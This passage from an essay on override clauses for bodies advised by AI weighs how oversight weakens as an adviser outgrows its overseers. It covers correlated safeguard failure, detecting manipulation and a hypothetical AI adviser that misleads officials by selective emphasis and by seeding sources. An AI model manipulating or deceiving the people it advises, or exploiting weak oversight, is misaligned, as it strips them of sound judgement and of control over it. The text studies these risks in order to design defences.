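Two provisions of the draft suit a council less well. Under the first, the AI should avoid reframing a question if it expects this to frustrate the user, and should consider whether she would be grateful for it, now or in hindsight. The draft gives the AI more reason to speak up when the stakes are high, but a council that dislikes bad news still needs to be warned about the cost of its bridge. Under the second, the AI may gently point out biases in the user's thinking, which on a divided council could discredit a member who had good reason to object.

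Forethought calls the draft exploratory and its conclusions very tentative, based on a couple of days' work. The draft compares the proposed behaviour with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four scenarios. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. The systems mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how he was making the decision. This is weak evidence about advisers in general, because there were only four scenarios and the draft's own author judged the answers. A body could still write the proposed behaviour into its contract and test its adviser on invented cases.

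### Checks that fail together

All these designs need someone to confirm that the adviser behaves as intended. Rost argues that when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, safeguards that used to back one another up can fail at the same time.

Rost uses a central bank as an example of safeguards that still work separately. The bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators and their economists can question its governors, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership. A weakness in one safeguard leaves the others in place. Overseers of a system far more capable than they are can't follow its explanations, judge its answers to their questions or tell when to replace it, because all of these depend on the same ability to evaluate its work.

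The model clause has the same vulnerability. Members notice a warning sign, a checker investigates, and an outside reviewer examines the decision later. If each independently misses 30 per cent of manipulative advice, 2.7 per cent gets past all three, but if they all miss the same advice, 30 per cent does. A widening gap would make each of them miss more and make their failures overlap.

Rost writes about a hypothetical superintelligence with binding authority over a limited field, which has more power than an adviser. But the argument also applies to advisers, because Rost thinks the line between advising and deciding holds only while people can still judge for themselves. The court in *Loomis* could let a risk score inform a sentence without determining it because judges could assess defendants without the score. A formal power to override is not enough for a body that has lost that ability.

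Rost separates *opacity*, where people can't see a system's reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could see all of it and still not follow. Trade secrecy causes opacity, and a contract can require disclosure. Better research tools may also reduce opacity, but neither remedy would help with reasoning that no human could follow.

Rost builds this framework from democratic theory, which already assumes that citizens can follow the reasons their rulers give, so a verdict against a superhuman system could look predetermined. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for courts, central banks and the EU. A more practical problem is that Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough, so the definition gives a body no advance warning. The body could get some warning by planting known flaws in old recommendations every year and recording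 how many its checkers find.

### Recognising manipulation and checking facts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. In the clearest case, an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to mislead the reader most. A defender of equal ability can predict the same effect and warn the reader. If he is right, a body with a second AI system as capable as its adviser has a better chance of catching manipulation than one that relies on its own members or a weaker system.

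Christiano accepts that the argument is less clear when nobody can separate manipulation from ordinary deliberation, which happens most often with questions of value. If an adviser argues well that the lives of distant people should count for less, even an equally capable checker may be unable to tell whether the body's members are learning or being misled. Christiano expects a defender to notice eventually that the errors keep pushing in one direction. A body would need records of many decisions to see this pattern, which is another reason to log acceptances as well as overrides.

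Checking a claim is often easier than producing it. An engineer who would never have thought of a lorry ban can still calculate whether it would bring the load on the bridge within safe limits. Rost mentions research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger AI models. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a large question into small ones and verifying each answer before asking the next.

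These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. A checker can verify a load calculation from the calculation alone, but to detect manipulation she must predict how a message will affect its readers and know what a better adviser would have written. A body less capable than its adviser should therefore put less effort into judging whether advice is manipulative, and more into having the adviser support its case with claims that staff can test. Testing those claims still won't reveal options that the adviser left out.

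### Biased advisers in government

Writers on AI disagree about how much influence a capable but untrustworthy adviser would gain over a government. Rushing (2026) argues in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* that officials would have strong incentives to believe such an adviser. It would have been right many times before, their colleagues would rely on it too, and rivals who trusted it would move faster than those who didn't. The adviser might never need to lie, since it could stress some evidence and leave out the rest.

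Rushing imagines a politician whose AI falsely tells her that a long-serving aide is working against her. A think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails seem to confirm this, but the same AI has influenced both. This kind of influence threatens second opinions as much as it threatens the body's members, because a checker who consulted those sources would count the AI's opinion several times.

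One reply is that governments have long managed biased technical advisers. Human experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or lean towards one party, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This has caused problems but has not destroyed democracies. On this view, AI advisers will be similar unless decision makers can no longer understand the issues, even with help from advisers who disagree with one another, and the simple fallback options also become catastrophic.

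The comparison is weaker if one AI system serves a whole government. A human expert usually reaches only a few decision makers, who mostly decide for themselves whether to believe her. An AI system could summarise what all the decision makers read. Rushing therefore suggests limiting the memory that copies of a system share across government, and placing competing systems where they can expose one another's false claims. The systems might not expose them, and a minister who saw two systems contradict each other might side with the one she already preferred.

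Rushing argues from an imagined scenario in which the adviser is trying to spread particular falsehoods and nobody has taken precautions. The historical comparison rests on real experience, but only with human advisers. It is probably the better guide for now, since ministers can still find experts who understand the issues and disagree with the machine. The two conditions also imply that a government should protect both its access to rival advisers and a tolerable fallback.

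### What survives a large gap

When the adviser is much more capable than the body, the parts of an override clause that depend on legal authority or fixed procedure hold up best, and those that depend on someone noticing a problem hold up worst.

| Part of the clause | Under a large gap |
|---|---|
| Right to reject advice without anyone's consent | Survives, but is useful only with a workable fallback |
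| Rule that advice never takes effect because time has run out | Survives |
| Checks on sources, deadlines and measurements | Survive where staff can test the facts |
| The body's own weights | Survive if the adviser has not already shaped members' values |
| Giving no weight to unverified claims | Survives, but discards more good advice |
| Pause when two members are suspicious | Weak, because fewer members will notice anything |
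| Search for missing options | Fails without an equally capable second system |
| Yearly review | Can still find patterns, but not judge the quality of each decision |

A body can replace some weak parts of an override clause. If members rarely notice anything suspicious, the clerk could choose some major recommendations by lot for a full check. This doesn't depend on suspicion, though the checker still has to be able to find any problem.

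The body should also limit which subjects the adviser covers. Rost describes how a capable system's remit tends to grow because it has performed well, a crisis seems to demand it, or the boundaries were never clear. Rost thinks independent reviewers could contain this growth by enforcing legal limits. A clause could list the adviser's subjects and make each one lapse after two years unless the body votes to renew it.

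A body will also give up more by rejecting honest advice as its adviser becomes more capable. In the toll-contract example, the council should have rejected the advice if manipulation was more than 9 per cent likely. If a more capable adviser raised the value of honest advice from 100 points to 300, that threshold would rise to 52 per cent. If its manipulative advice could also do 200 points more harm, the threshold would be 35 per cent. In both cases the council would have to follow advice it seriously distrusted unless it had a better fallback, which it might need a second AI system to prepare.

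If no such system exists, the body can restrict what it asks. Rost suggests confining a highly capable system to areas where people can judge it by results. A water board could then use its adviser to find leaks and forecast next year's demand, but not to plan the region's supply for the next fifty years, the kind of question where it most needs help.
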